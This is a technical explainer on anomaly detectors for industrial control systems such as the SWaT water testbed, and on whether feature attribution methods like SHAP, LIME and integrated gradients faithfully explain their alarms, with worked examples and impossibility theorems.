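# Explaining the errors of anomaly detectors in physical systems, and whether feature attributions can be trusted

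## What anomaly detectors do, how they go wrong, and what an explanation is for

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers control, such as a water plant or a network of traffic signals. Sensors measure the process, a controller applies programmed rules to the measurements, and actuators such as pumps and valves carry out the resulting commands. An anomaly detector is a model that reads the sensor and actuator data and classifies the system's behavior as normal or abnormal. If the behavior is classified as abnormal, the detector raises an alarm, and someone has to find the cause. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), divides the possible problems into attacks, in which an intruder feeds false values or commands into the system, and faults, such as a worn pump or a damaged sensor. The alarm may also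 be false, raised while the system is working normally.

In a water tank with a pump that draws water out, one sensor might measure the inflow and another the water level. The inflow, the level and the pump's state constrain one another. If water flows in while the pump is off, the level must rise at a rate that depends on the inflow and the tank's width. A constant level would then be anomalous, even though each reading looks normal on its own. This is the main reason to use a model that takes all the readings together instead of setting a separate limit on each.

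Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant in Singapore that the research centre iTrust built for security experiments, begins with a tank like this. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, recorded the plant's 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days and attacked it during the last four. They report 36 attacks, while iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. Water Distribution (WADI) is a neighbouring testbed that can take in SWaT's treated water. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks in total. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant. According to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022), the Eastman Company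 based it on a real process and changed some details to protect its proprietary rights.

### Two kinds of detector

Some detectors are classifiers. Their designers train them on labelled readings from normal operation and from attacks, and they learn which patterns go with which label. For the tank, the training data would be a long record of level, flow and pump status, together with a log of when somebody tampered with them. Such logs are scarce. Luo and colleagues found very few detectors of this kind in the literature, which they attribute to the manual work of labelling. Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that normal readings vastly outnumber anomalous ones, so some researchers create synthetic anomalies to make up for the shortage.

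The other kind trains on normal data alone. (Moriano and colleagues call this semi-supervised learning; other authors call it unsupervised.) Fung, Zeng and Bauer describe the usual procedure for industrial plants in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. The model takes a window of recent readings and predicts the next value of every sensor and actuator. The detector then compares the predictions with the real values. The difference is called the reconstruction error, and the detector raises an alarm when the total error over all features passes a threshold. Suppose the water level in the tank is 640 mm, with water coming in and the pump off. The model might predict 641 mm for the next reading. If the sensor then reports 700 mm, the error is large and the alarm goes off, even though the model's training data contained no attacks. A common variant, the autoencoder, compresses the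 readings into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds them from it. Its error is the difference between the original and rebuilt readings.

Designers commonly set the threshold by running the trained model on normal data held back from training and taking a high percentile of the errors. Fung and colleagues used the 99.95th percentile for their neural networks. SWaT produces 86,400 readings a day, so even if the plant ran just as it did during the held-back period, about 43 readings a day (0.05%) would exceed the threshold. Readings from neighbouring seconds tend to exceed it together, so there would be fewer separate alarms.

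A detector of this second kind can catch an attack that no one has seen before, but it treats anything unfamiliar in the plant's behavior as a sign of an anomaly, harmful or not.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alarm on data labelled normal, and a missed detection is a failure to raise an alarm on data labelled anomalous. The table shows invented counts for 10,000 readings from the tank.

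| | Labelled anomalous | Labelled normal |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 900 | 100 (false alarms) |
| No alarm | 300 (missed detections) | 8,700 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, here 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. Recall is the share of anomalous readings that the detector caught, here 900 out of 1,200, or 0.75. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here about 0.82. Accuracy is a poor guide because anomalies are rare. In this table, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 88% of the time. The table's 12% share of anomalies is realistic, since *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports that about 12% of the test data is anomalous for SWaT and 6% for WADI.

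Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but usually brings more false alarms, so a designer has to balance the two. False alarms can make up a large share of what a detector flags. Luo and colleagues cite an early detector with a precision of 70% on SWaT and just under 54% on WADI, so nearly half of what it flagged in WADI was labelled normal.

All these figures depend on the labels being correct. Strictly, a "false alarm" is a disagreement between the detector and whoever labelled the data, and either could be wrong.

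### Where an apparent error can come from

An apparent error may come from the label rather than the detector. The first version of SWaT's seven "normal" days began with half an hour in which the plant was emptying its storage tank, so the level reading changed with no flow to account for it. iTrust describes such draining as maintenance outside normal operations, and later issued a version without it. In WADI, iTrust removed readings from periods when the plant had been unstable and corrected the dates in the table of attacks. Even with an accurate log, labels can be misleading just after an attack ends, because Goh and colleagues labelled readings by each attack's start and end times and a tank may take a while to recover. The fix in such cases is to correct the record, since retraining on the same labels would teach the model their errors.

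The draining episode could also expose a missing input. Suppose the engineers decide that draining is normal and should not raise an alarm. A detector that reads only level, flow and pump status cannot distinguish a tank that somebody is draining from one that leaks, however much it is trained on those readings. It also needs the position of the drain valve or the maintenance schedule. Designers sometimes leave an input out on purpose. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) excluded SWaT's chemical analysers from training because their baseline had shifted by 18 standard deviations between records. An attack on an analyser can therefore be detected only through its effects elsewhere.

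The window may be too short. Fung and colleagues gave their networks the previous 50 readings, which in SWaT is 50 seconds. Anomalies in such systems sometimes take several minutes to show, according to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021). If the tank leaks a millimetre a minute, the level falls by less than a millimetre within the window, and ripples on the surface could easily hide that. A longer window would help, and so would a running total of small errors, which some older statistical detectors keep.

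A model can also predict well but have a badly set threshold. If its designers set the threshold using data from quiet days, splashing when the tank fills fast may push the prediction error above it. A single threshold is especially hard to set for a plant that makes several products, because the readings are noisier for some products than for others. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) therefore computes a separate threshold for each product of the Tennessee Eastman process.

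Changes in operating conditions, which Moriano and colleagues call concept drift, can also cause errors. In one form of drift, the mix of readings changes but their meaning stays the same. For example, a hot summer may draw the tank down further than the model has seen, but the same readings still indicate a leak. In the other form, the same readings come to mean something different. An outflow that used to indicate a burst pipe may be normal once a stronger pump is installed. The model needs newer data in both cases, and in the second, the old labels also need to be rechecked.

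The effects of changed conditions and a bad threshold are hard to separate in practice. In *CANDI*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) updated a SWaT detector as the data shifted, and its F1 score at one threshold setting rose from 0.29 to 0.75. AUROC, which measures how well the errors rank anomalous readings above normal ones across all thresholds, rose only from 0.83 to 0.89. The original model apparently still distinguished the two kinds of reading fairly well, so much of the reason for its low F1 score seems to have been a threshold that no longer fitted the data.

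The obvious precaution against change is to train on every condition the plant will meet, but a detector trained this way can miss more deviations. Islam and Carden compared one detector trained on three product mixes with separate detectors for each mix. In stress tests that used product changes as stand-ins for attacks, the pooled detector missed the deviation in 77.8% of scenarios, while the separate detectors missed none. The pooled detector had been trained to treat all three mixes as normal, and it also treated many conditions in between as normal.

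So the same series of false alarms can require a corrected label, a new input, a longer window, a different threshold or fresh training data, and choosing the wrong repair does harm. Raising the threshold would stop the false alarms about draining but also cause the detector to miss small leaks. Retraining on last month's data would correct for real drift, but if that data contains an unnoticed attack, the model will learn the attack as normal behaviour.

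Government agencies have started to treat this as a plant safety problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error. It lists lack of explainability as a separate risk, because errors are hard to diagnose and correct when nobody understands how the model reached its decision.

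### What an attribution offers, and three questions to ask of it

Feature attribution is one proposed remedy. A feature is one input to the detector, usually the reading of one sensor or the state of one actuator, and an attribution scores how much each feature contributed to one output of the model. For the tank, the scores might be 0.6 for the level sensor, 0.3 for the flow sensor and 0.1 for the pump. The crudest method ranks the features by their own reconstruction errors. SHAP and LIME, two widely used general methods, alter the inputs many times and record how the output changes, while other methods use the model's internal calculations. Fung and colleagues point out that attribution is attractive in industrial plants because each feature corresponds to a physical component, so an operator can read the ranking as a list of places to look.

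Whether the operator should do so depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the attribution describes what the model computed (faithfulness). The second is whether it points to the physical cause. Researchers test this by manipulating a known sensor or actuator and checking how often the attribution ranks it at or near the top (localisation accuracy). The third is whether the attribution helps a person find the error. A helpful explanation should lead people to follow the detector when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance).

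The tank shows how an attribution can pass one of these tests and fail the next. An intruder stops the pump and forges its status signal so that the record still shows it running. The model predicts that the level will fall, but it rises. The level sensor accounts for nearly all of the reconstruction error, so a ranking by error puts it first. That ranking describes the alarm faithfully, but the level sensor is the one instrument reporting the trouble correctly, and a technician who recalibrates it leaves the tank filling. A method such as SHAP might also give weight to the pump signal, since the model predicted a fall because of it, but the pump would not necessarily rank first.

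Something similar happens in the SWaT data. In one attack, the experimenters raised the reading of AIT504, an analyser that measures the conductivity of purified water, and the plant responded by shutting down its reverse-osmosis stage. Fung and colleagues found that the analyser's prediction error was too small to set off their detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and their readings had drifted from expected values. *DARTs* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different detector. During an attack on the same analyser, the analyser's anomaly score stayed fairly stable while high scores spread to the flow meters, pumps and pressure meters around it. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes mistaking such symptoms for the cause as a common failing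 of methods that rank features by how far they deviate, and calls it the "symptom-as-cause" trap.

An explanation that locates the anomaly correctly also may not help the technician. Suppose the ranking puts the pump first, and the pump did stop, but because a maintenance crew switched it off as planned. The technician needs to know whether to ignore the alarm, and the ranking doesn't tell her. She may even take the alarm more seriously because it comes with a plausible reason.

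The converse is also false. A scoring method that always ranked the pump first, regardless of what the model computed, would be right in every test where the pump was the target.

Explaining why the detector was wrong, as opposed to what happened in the plant, poses a further difficulty because attribution methods divide the credit only among the model's inputs. A drain valve whose state is not an input gets no score, and neither do readings from before the window began, the label or the threshold. At best, then, the scores give a person something to reason from. If the level sensor dominates an alarm while the flow reading is zero and the pump is off, an engineer who knows the plant may ask whether somebody was draining the tank.

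## How attribution scores are computed for a detector

The methods are easiest to compare on one small detector. Suppose that two gauges, x₁ and x₂, measure the level of the same tank in tenths of a metre above a low-water mark, and that x₃ is the flow through a drain that normally stays shut. The tank may stand at any level, but the gauges should agree and the drain should be dry, so the detector computes the anomaly score

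f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² + x₃²

The readings are now (3, 1, 0). The score is 4, which sets off an alarm, and an attribution method has to divide responsibility for that score among the three readings.

Fung and colleagues distinguish black-box attribution methods, which only run the model on chosen inputs, from white-box methods, which also use its gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. A plant that bought its detector as a sealed product may be able to use only black-box methods.

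### Ranking by reconstruction error

The simplest ranking needs no extra runs of the model. For each feature j, the detector has already computed

sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where x̂ⱼ is the predicted value. The operator sorts the features by sⱼ. Designers normally rescale the features first, since otherwise a level in millimetres would swamp a flow in cubic metres. Some detectors make no prediction. For PASAD, a statistical detector that measures how far each signal has departed from its usual pattern, Fung and colleagues ranked the features by that distance instead.

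The small detector behaves like a model that predicts gauge 1 from gauge 2 and always predicts zero drain flow. Its errors are 4 for gauge 1 and 0 for the drain. Gauge 2 has no error because the model doesn't predict it. If the designer had predicted gauge 2 from gauge 1 instead, the whole error would have been on gauge 2. A real detector would predict both gauges and probably show an error on each. The ranking therefore shows where the readings differed from the predictions, but not which inputs led the model to those predictions.

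### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input at a time and records how the score changes. It needs a baseline, b, to supply the replacement values. Fung and colleagues, who call the method counterfactual attribution, used each feature's average over normal data. They computed it in two ways:

additive: Aⱼ = f(b with feature j at its observed value) − f(b)

subtractive: Aⱼ = f(x) − f(x with feature j at its baseline value)

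With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the additive scores are 9, 1 and 0. Setting gauge 1 alone to 3 creates a disagreement of 3, and setting gauge 2 alone to 1 creates a disagreement of 1. The subtractive scores are 3, −5 and 0. Gauge 2's score is negative because returning it to 0 would increase the disagreement and raise the anomaly score from 4 to 9. Neither set adds up to 4, because the effects of gauges 1 and 2 depend on each other's readings.

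The method takes little compute, since a detector with 51 features needs only 52 runs. But averages are awkward baselines for actuators. A pump that runs 60% of the time has an average state of 0.6, even though it can only be off (0) or on (1).

### Fitting a simple model: LIME and LEMNA

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes many inputs at once. It generates random variations z of the observation, runs the detector on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The fit minimises

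Σₖ πₖ · [f(zₖ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzₖⱼ]²

where πₖ is the closeness weight of the k-th variation. The coefficients wⱼ are the attributions. For small, symmetrical variations around (3, 1, 0), they come out at about 4, −4 and 0, the slopes of the score at that point.

These slopes measure only how the detector's score would respond to a small further change. They don't depend on how far either gauge has strayed from normal, so gauge 2 gets a slope as large as gauge 1's even if gauge 2 is reading its usual value. The variations are random, so two runs on the same alarm can give somewhat different attribution scores.

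LEMNA, a method designed for security applications, works in the same way but fits a more flexible model. It combines several linear models in a mixture, so that it can follow a detector whose behaviour bends near the observation. It also applies a penalty, the fused lasso, to differences between the coefficients of neighbouring inputs:

Σⱼ |wⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ|

It makes sense for consecutive readings of one sensor to have similar weights, but there is less reason to apply the penalty between the last reading of a flow meter and the first reading of a pump just because their columns are adjacent.

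### Shapley values and SHAP

The two kinds of occlusion disagree because an input's effect depends on which other inputs already have their observed values. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all the possibilities. Start with every input at the baseline, switch the inputs to their observed values one by one, and credit each with the change in the score at its turn. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

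φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of n inputs, S is any subset of N that excludes i, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their observed values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n inputs in which the inputs before i are exactly those in S.

The credits add up to the observed score minus the baseline's score. An input that never changes the score gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal credit. Only the Shapley value has these properties and also gives each input the sum of its separate credits when two games are added together.

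The drain flow x₃ is 0 in the observation and in each baseline below, so it never changes the score and its Shapley value is 0. That leaves two gauges and two orders, each with a weight of one half. The scores needed for the calculation are these:

| Gauges at their observed values | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1, 0) | Baseline (3, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gauge 1 only | 9 | 4 | 0 |
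| Gauge 2 only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the baseline (0, 0, 0):

φ₁ = ½(9 − 0) + ½(4 − 1) = 6

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(4 − 9) = −2

With the baseline (1, 1, 0):

φ₁ = ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 4

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 0

Both sets sum to 4, but an operator would read them differently. According to the first, gauge 1 drove the alarm and gauge 2 partly offset it, because once gauge 1 is at 3, moving gauge 2 from 0 to 1 narrows the gap. According to the second, gauge 2 contributed nothing.

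The last column of the table is more troubling because the blame moves to the other gauge. With the baseline (3, 3, 0), gauge 1 gets 0 and gauge 2 gets 4. The model and the readings have not changed, and all three baselines are normal states of the tank with a score of 0. The detector only measures whether the gauges disagree. Which gauge is wrong depends on the true water level, and choosing a baseline means assuming what that level is.

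SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of practical methods for estimating these values. Instead of using one baseline, it usually averages over a sample of normal data, called the background dataset. If the tank stood at 1 in half of the background data and at 3 in the other half, the gauges would get 2 each. The background data plays the same role as a baseline, and it is either chosen by a person or set by default. Fung and colleagues list SHAP among the methods that need no baseline, which is true only in the sense that the user need not supply a single reference point.

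Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, describe three ways to fill in the inputs outside S. One is to use fixed values such as the mean or zero. Another is to draw values from the data as if the features were independent. Both can produce states that the plant could never be in, such as one gauge at 3 and the other at 0 in the same tank, and the detector's output there still counts towards the attribution. The third way is to estimate the average output given the observed values in S,

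v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

for instance by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the observation. This avoids most impossible states but is harder to compute.

The number of groups S is a problem too. With 51 inputs there are 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion. Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, runs the detector on a sample of groups and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. The variables are switches that show whether each input has its observed value, and a group of size s gets the weight

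(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of groups of that size. With these weights the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Other versions save work by using the model's structure. TreeSHAP computes exact values for collections of decision trees in a reasonable time, and DeepSHAP makes estimates for neural networks.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

White-box methods differentiate the score instead of running the model on many altered inputs. Fung and colleagues computed the saliency map as the input multiplied by the gradient:

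Aⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

At (3, 1, 0), the gradients are 4, −4 and 0, so the scores are 12, −4 and 0. The formula has no explicit baseline, but an input whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. If the designer has rescaled the features so that zero is the average, the average becomes an implicit baseline. Gradients also suit actuators poorly, because they describe the effect of a tiny change in a pump's state, while a real pump only switches on or off.

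Because a gradient can change sharply from one point to the next, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. Fung and colleagues used 50 copies, with noise equal to a tenth of the input's range. Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline to the observation, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance that the input has moved:

Aⱼ ≈ (xⱼ − bⱼ) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(b + (k/n)(x − b))/∂xⱼ, for k = 1 to n

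With the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the 200 steps that Fung and colleagues used, integrated gradients gives the gauges scores of 6.03 and −2.01. With more steps, the scores approach the Shapley values, 6 and −2. The two methods agree here because the detector's score is quadratic. For a score of x₁²x₂ and a baseline of zero, Shapley values split the credit equally, while integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds. Expected gradients is a variant that averages the results over many baselines drawn at random from normal training data.

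Developers designed these refinements largely for images, and Fung and colleagues suggest two reasons why they may not carry over to plants. Physical processes follow more exact dynamics than images do, so random noise does not help in the same way, and no single reference state can represent a plant's normal operation.

The next table gives the scores for the two gauges at the first two baselines.

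| Method | Access needed | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Error of each feature | 4, none | 4, none |
| Additive occlusion | Runs of the model | 9, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Subtractive occlusion | Runs of the model | 3, −5 | 4, 0 |
| LIME, small variations | Runs of the model | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |
| Shapley values | Runs of the model | 6, −2 | 4, 0 |
| Saliency map | Gradients | 12, −4 | 12, −4 |
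| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 6, −2 | 4, 0 |

The sorting rule can also change which feature ranks first. Fung and colleagues rank features from the highest score to the lowest, which puts gauge 1 first in every row. Sorting by absolute value would put gauge 2 first under subtractive occlusion at (0, 0, 0).

### Choosing which output to explain

The small detector has a single output, but a reconstruction model has one for every sensor and actuator, so someone has to choose which number the attribution should explain.

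One option is to explain the total error. Fung and colleagues used the error averaged over the features for occlusion and the gradient methods. But the public software for LIME and SHAP requires a model with one output. For these two methods and LEMNA, they explained only the model's output for the feature with the largest error. If three features have errors of 9, 8 and 8, this explains the output behind only 36% of the total error. If the feature with the largest error is only a symptom, the attributions show which inputs shaped the prediction of that symptom. They may point to the cause, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

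Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, sort the features by reconstruction error and keep the top ones that together make up a chosen share of the total. For each of these features, they run Kernel SHAP on the reconstructed value, not on the error, and score every other input by its effect on that value. An input counts as contributing to the anomaly if it pushed the reconstruction away from the true value, and as offsetting the anomaly if it pushed the reconstruction towards it.

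The procedure would suit the forged pump signal described earlier, in which an intruder stops the pump but the record still shows it running. Suppose the autoencoder's average reconstruction of the level over the background data is 640 mm. The pump signal lowers this by 15 mm and the inflow raises it by 5 mm, so the model reconstructs 630 mm, while the sensor reads 660 mm. The procedure lists the pump signal as contributing to the error because it moved the reconstruction away from the sensor reading, and the inflow as offsetting the error because it moved the reconstruction closer. This explanation gives a technician a reason to check the pump.

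The SHAP values in this example add up to −10 mm, the difference between this reconstruction and the average one, not to the 30 mm error. The procedure also gives the level sensor no score for its own reconstruction. If the level sensor itself had failed, it would appear at the top of the list as the feature with the large error. The scores below it would only explain why the model reconstructed a different level, so an operator who first checked the feature with the highest SHAP value would inspect a healthy pump.

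### Combining scores over a window of time

A window of 50 readings from SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators has 2,550 inputs, and a method that scores each separately produces 2,550 numbers. The usual remedy is to add up the scores of each sensor over the window. Mishra and colleagues write this as

φⱼ = Σ_τ Φ(τ, j)

where Φ(τ, j) is the score of sensor j at moment τ. Positive and negative scores can cancel. A sensor with +5 at one moment and −5 at the next gets a total of 0, the same as a sensor that had no effect. Adding up absolute values avoids this but loses the direction.

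Some systems don't combine the scores by sensor. Franco de la Peña and colleagues describe a detector for rotating machinery that turns each sensor's last 100 seconds into statistics such as the root mean square and the kurtosis, a measure of how prone the signal is to extreme values. Each statistic then gets its own SHAP value. A maintenance engineer would have to work out what a high score for kurtosis implies about a bearing.

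ShaTS, a method by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, groups the inputs before computing the Shapley values. Each group acts as one player, so its readings enter or leave together. The user can group the inputs by moment, which shows when the problem arose, by sensor or actuator, which shows where, or by process, which covers all the instruments in one part of the plant. For the SWaT window above, these options would give 50, 51 and 6 players respectively, instead of 2,550. Six players have only 64 possible combinations, so a computer can evaluate every one without sampling. They report that ShaTS runs faster than SHAP and uses fewer resources.

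Grouping a sensor's readings before assigning credit can give a different result from crediting each reading separately and adding up the credit afterwards. Suppose a detector's score rises from 0 to 1 only when two readings of sensor A and one reading of sensor B are all abnormal. If each reading is credited separately, each gets ⅓, so A's total is ⅔ and B's is ⅓. If the readings are grouped by sensor first, A and B each get ½, because the score does not rise without both. The grouped result seems closer to what an operator wants to know, since a sensor should not gain credit just for having more readings in the window.

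Attribution scores must be computed quickly if operators are to see them during an incident. Fung and colleagues' example scripts take between 20 minutes and two hours to compute saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA scores for 150 time steps of a single SWaT attack.

A forecasting detector predicts each reading from a window of earlier ones, so the reading that sets off the alarm is not among the inputs. If an intruder changes a sensor at time t and the detector catches it immediately, the 50 readings in the window all predate the change, and LIME or SHAP can only assign scores to those. The raw error does include the new reading. An autoencoder avoids this problem because the readings it checks are also its inputs.

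### Comparing an anomaly with similar normal states

If the result depends so much on the baseline, an obvious improvement is to choose one that fits the circumstances. Mishra and colleagues do this in their conditional attribution method, published in September 2026. To score sensor j, they set its readings aside and look at the rest of the window, which they call the context. They search the records of normal operation for the K windows whose context is most similar. Then they replace sensor j's readings with those from each of the K windows in turn, run the detector, and average the fall in the anomaly score:

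φⱼ = (1/K) Σ over similar windows W′ of [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j taken from W′) ]

This method is subtractive occlusion with a baseline chosen separately for each sensor. To make the search for similar windows faster and less sensitive to noise, the method first compresses the windows with either a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns a compact description of normal data) or UMAP, which keeps similar windows close together. Replacing a single reading or a short stretch can also show when the anomaly began. With 51 sensors and, say, ten similar windows for each, one explanation takes about 510 runs of the detector. The paper also proves a limit on how far these scores can differ from scores that ignore the context.

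The method gives the two gauges equal scores. When gauge 2 reads 1, gauge 1 normally reads 1 too, so replacing gauge 1's reading removes the whole score of 4. When gauge 1 reads 3, gauge 2 normally reads 3, so replacing gauge 2's reading also removes 4. A tie fits the evidence better than any of the Shapley results above, because the readings are not enough to tell which gauge is wrong. The two scores sum to 8 because the method does not divide a fixed total between the gauges.

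Adding a third gauge that also reads 1 breaks the tie. Suppose the detector sums the squared differences between the three pairs of gauges, for a score of 8. Gauge 1's context is now two gauges that both read 1, so its replacement is 1 and the score falls by 8. Gauge 2's context is one gauge at 3 and one at 1. The closest normal state has both at 2, so gauge 2's replacement is 2 and the score falls by only 2, to 6. The same is true of gauge 3. Gauge 1 therefore gets an attribution of 8, and the other two get 2 each.

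The method works here because most of the context is normal. In the SWaT attack on the analyser AIT504, however, the plant had already shut down its reverse-osmosis stage when the alarm came, so much of the context was itself a consequence of the attack. The comparison could still be useful if the most similar normal windows come from ordinary shutdowns, but if the training data contains no shutdowns, even the closest match may be poor.

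*BREAD* (Zwetsloot, August 2026) also explains an anomalous observation using baseline information from normal operation. The method is meant for statistical process monitoring, in which a detector monitors a process as it runs and a separate diagnosis step then finds the features that moved away from normal. According to Zwetsloot, existing general-purpose methods either scale badly to many features or give credit to features that contain only noise. Zwetsloot proves that BREAD is more faithful than LIME when the anomaly is a shift in the average of some features. LIME can mislead in that case because its coefficients depend on the slope at the observation and not on the distance from normal. In the gauge example, if the tank has been standing at 1, only gauge 1 has shifted, but LIME's coefficients are 4 and −4.

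### Turning scores into prose

A list of signed attribution scores is hard to read for anyone who doesn't know the method, so several groups now have a language model rewrite it as an explanation. The 2026 examples below come from medicine and finance, not industrial plants, but the procedure would be the same for a detector.

Musicco, Danese and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Are You Explaining To?* that if a language model is simply given the scores and asked to explain them, its text can confuse attribution with causation, and can be persuasive while contradicting the evidence from the model being explained. Their system, XstrAI, treats the SHAP scores as fixed evidence that the language models may not alter. One language model plans what a given audience needs, another writes the text, and a third checks it against the scores and can send it back a limited number of times. In tests on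 diabetes and stroke predictions, XstrAI did better than all 11 other approaches for patients and clinicians, and about as well as the best of them for data scientists.

*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) describes a system that explains why a transaction's risk score differs from those of similar past transactions. The system retrieves the similar transactions, computes SHAP values for the difference, has a language model reason from them, and checks the result with fixed rules. Dou and Cao report that its diagnoses were more consistent and traceable than those the same language model gave without these steps.

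Checks of this kind can catch mistakes that the language model adds, but not mistakes already in the scores. Suppose the water level in the tank is 3 and gauge 2 is stuck at 1. The software uses the baseline (0, 0, 0) and passes on Shapley values of 6 for gauge 1 and −2 for gauge 2. The language model writes that gauge 1 was the main reason for the alarm and that gauge 2's reading partly counteracted it. This agrees with the scores, so a checker that compares the two will approve the text, and a technician will go to replace the working gauge. If the system also writes a version for the plant manager from the same scores, that version will repeat the error.

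An engineer could at least notice something odd in the numbers, such as a negative score for one of two gauges that should agree, but that detail is lost in the prose. Including the baseline in the text would help. "Compared with a tank at its low-water mark, gauge 1 reads high" is clumsy, but a technician who can see that the tank is a third of a metre above the mark would know at once that the comparison is wrong.

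## Proofs and model tests of whether attributions are faithful

An engineer can draw false conclusions from correctly computed Shapley values. In the two-gauge example, at readings of (3, 1, 0), the slope of the anomaly score is 4 for gauge 1 and −4 for gauge 2, so the score would rise with a slightly higher reading on gauge 1 and fall with a slightly higher reading on gauge 2. With a baseline of (3, 3, 0), the Shapley values are 0 for gauge 1 and 4 for gauge 2. An engineer could easily take these to mean that gauge 1 has no effect on the score and that a higher reading on gauge 2 would raise it.

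*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

### The impossibility theorems

The theorems apply to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

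Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[ f(X) ], with X drawn from the baseline

A linear method here is one that treats features separately when the model does, so if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), the score of feature j depends only on fⱼ. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. LIME, plain gradients and occlusion are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how the model's output would respond if feature j moved by up to δ from its present value. There are two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and the engineer chooses between them using only the attribution. Call the chance of correctly choosing "rises" the specificity and the chance of correctly choosing "falls" the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. The main theorem is then

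specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0. Either guess reaches this limit exactly, so no rule for reading the attributions can do better.

The proof is short for a model that depends on feature j alone. Completeness and linearity together force its score to be

φⱼ = f(xⱼ) − E[ f(Xⱼ) ]

The second term depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from xⱼ. Changing the model there, while leaving it unchanged near xⱼ, can give φⱼ any value. Suppose a detector reads a single level gauge, which now stands at 3, and the baseline is 1. Two versions of the detector both give an anomaly score of 0 at a reading of 1 and 4 at a reading of 3, so the attribution is 4 in both. Near 3, however, the score rises with the reading in one version and falls in the other.

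The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around its present one, which excludes a pump that is only on or off, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the engineer is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near xⱼ with linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this second assumption. Linear models do not meet it, and all the common methods recover their behaviour correctly.

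The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained detector is not designed to make its explanations wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection by averaging over simple models. One example is the family of curves f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8. The attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

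They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and recorded how the networks' outputs changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the change, or whether there would be a sizeable change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the networks was an anomaly detector for a plant, so the experimental results may not fully apply to such detectors, but the proof does not depend on what a network is used for.

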